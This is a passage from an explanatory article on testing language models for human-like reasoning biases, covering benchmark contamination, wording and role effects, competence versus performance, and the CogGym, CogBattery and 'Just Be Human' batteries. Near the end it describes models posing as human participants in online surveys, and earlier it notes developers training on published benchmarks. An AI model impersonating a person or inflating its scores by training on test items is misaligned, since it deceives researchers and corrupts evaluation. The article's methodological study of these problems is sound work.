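Hagendorff and colleagues showed that a model can quickly learn how to solve puzzles like the lily-pad problem. GPT-3's accuracy on them rose from 12 to 92 percent after it saw seven solved examples. The study's 150 puzzles were new but kept the same three structures, so they guard better against a model recalling the wording than against it recalling the method.

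A stronger check changes the structure of the problem. If the lily pads grew by the same area every day instead of doubling, they would cover half the lake in half the time, and a model that still subtracted one day would be wrong. Binz and Schulz's version of the bat-and-ball problem, in which the bat costs more than the bat, is a test of this kind.

STEER-ME makes exact recall unlikely by continually generating new questions. People write templates, a language model adapts them to settings such as medicine or sport, people check the results, and a program fills in new numbers. A model could still learn the templates. Developers can also deliberately train on a published benchmark. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) lists STEER, with about 600,000 questions, among the datasets for a project that trained models on economic problems. Such training may teach real skills, but a high STEER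 score afterwards is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar decisions.

### Wording, language and role

The reordered cards misled a model from 2020, but newer models can also respond to irrelevant features of a question. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a version of the selection task, whose logic doesn't depend on the language, the models did significantly better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian, which showed signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule instead of evidence that could refute it.

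Such effects aren't universal. In STEER-ME, performance was generally stable when the same kind of problem changed setting or switched from "I" to "she". Evaluators can address these effects by asking each question in several wordings and publishing the spread along with the average. An average of 70 percent could come from a model that scores 70 percent on every wording, or from one that scores 95 percent on one wording and 45 percent on another.

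The role a prompt assigns can matter as much as its wording. *Rationality Check!* begins its questionnaires and puzzles with "Please act like a participant in this survey", and its games with "Please act as a human player". A model that follows these instructions well could lose points by imitating a common human error. A model that answers correctly may have ignored the instructions or may be playing a careful participant.

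Testers can check whether the instruction changes the scores by asking the same questions with it, without it, and with an instruction to give the best answer. If the scores differ, each one describes the model in a particular role, and the report should name that role. Andrews's proposed consistency tests also apply within a single role.

### What a model can do and what it did

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A test records performance. Tiredness may make a student fail a sum they can do, and a student may also guess the right answer to a sum they can't do.

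GPT-3 failed most of Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, partly because it wasn't reminded to use algebra. Adding the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" raised its correct answers from 5 to 28 percent and cut its tempting wrong answers from 80 to 29 percent. An earlier version of the study, Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), reworded the bat-and-ball type of puzzle to remove the misleading "more than", and GPT-3 then got every one right. It could evidently do the arithmetic but couldn't reliably identify which calculation to do.

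The published study also used trick questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", where the correct name is Noah. A model that answers "two" may have overlooked the mistake, or it may not know the story. So after each wrong answer, the researchers asked about the fact directly in a new session. They counted the error as a failure to notice only if the model knew the fact. More benchmarks could use this easy check.

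Good results can also mislead. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models solved 15 percent of the puzzles, but they tended to answer every type of puzzle by repeating the most frequent number in the question. Almost all of their correct answers came from one type, where this method gives the right answer.

A single result doesn't prove whether a model has an ability. Testing it with different instructions and time limits gives better evidence. But a model's ordinary performance is sometimes more relevant than its best result under any prompt, because most people who ask it about a price won't add a sentence about algebra.

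### Species-fair comparison

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has called for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, which give both a fair chance to show what they can do. Researchers who study animals have long faced the problem of unfair tests. A dog that fails a test with red and green buttons may be unable to tell the colours apart, so the test reveals little about its intelligence.

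Giving people and models the same materials is a start. Wu and colleagues write a single specification for each experiment in CogGym, and a program turns it into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so the instructions, questions and possible answers match closely. This is much better than taking the human scores from an old paper, as *Rationality Check!* does, because that paper may have used different wording or tested an unusual group of people.

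The same test can favour people or machines. Some classic items ask whether more English words begin with "r" or have it as their third letter. Language models read text in fragments that are often longer than a letter, so they have to know how a fragment is spelled, while people can see its letters. A model that answers incorrectly may be bad at spelling rather than at judging frequencies.

Written reasoning raises a similar problem, since Hagendorff and colleagues compare it to a person working on a notepad. If the people in an experiment had to answer in their heads, researchers could stop the model from writing out its reasoning. They could also give people paper and plenty of time. The first comparison measures quick answers and the second measures what each can achieve with help, so a model might do better than people on one and worse on the other. When Hagendorff and colleagues stopped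 ChatGPT-4 from writing out its reasoning, its share of correct answers fell only from 95 to 88 percent, so its lead over people didn't depend on written reasoning.

### Batteries for current models

CogGym is the largest of the 2026 batteries, with 258 experiments from 100 papers. Wu and colleagues ran it on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of its questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no right answer, so the researchers measured how closely each model's average answers matched people's. They used R², the squared correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together.

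| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models generally matched people better, but they improved much more slowly at this than at mathematics and programming. These figures don't measure rationality, because a model could differ from people when it judges worse, when it judges better, or when the question is a matter of opinion.

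Even when a model shows the same effect as people, it may produce it differently. One of CogBattery's tasks is the n-back. Participants watch a sequence and respond whenever an item matches the one a set number of places earlier, such as two. Some items are lures, which match an item at a nearby but wrong position. Both people and models respond to lures more often than to control items, but the models also respond far more often than people to ordinary items that match nothing relevant. If Hou and colleagues had reported only the lure effect, the models would have looked much more like people than they were.

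CogBattery also asked test-takers how confident they were in their answers. For most models, confidence predicted whether an answer was right less well than it did for people. When the models could bet on their answers, most placed the same bet every time, including some that answered accurately. A test that counted only correct answers would miss this weakness, which matters when someone has to decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

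In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) tested whether 11 classic bias questions could detect models that pose as people in online surveys. They collected answers from 914 people and 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5.0 Opus, and trained a standard classifier to tell the two groups apart from their answers alone. On models it had not seen in training, the classifier ranked a random model as more machine-like than a random person about 99 percent of the time. Three questions were enough for nearly the same result. The classifier did almost as well, at about 98 percent, against a system built to imitate survey participants.

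The classifier never learned which answers were right or biased. One question is how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. A respondent who immediately gives the correct answer, 45, might look suspicious because it is correct. Dgani and colleagues also used only one version of each question. Their disease question, for example, describes the options in terms of lives saved, but testing a respondent for framing would also require an answer to the version about deaths. The battery can therefore identify a model very accurately without measuring how rational it is.
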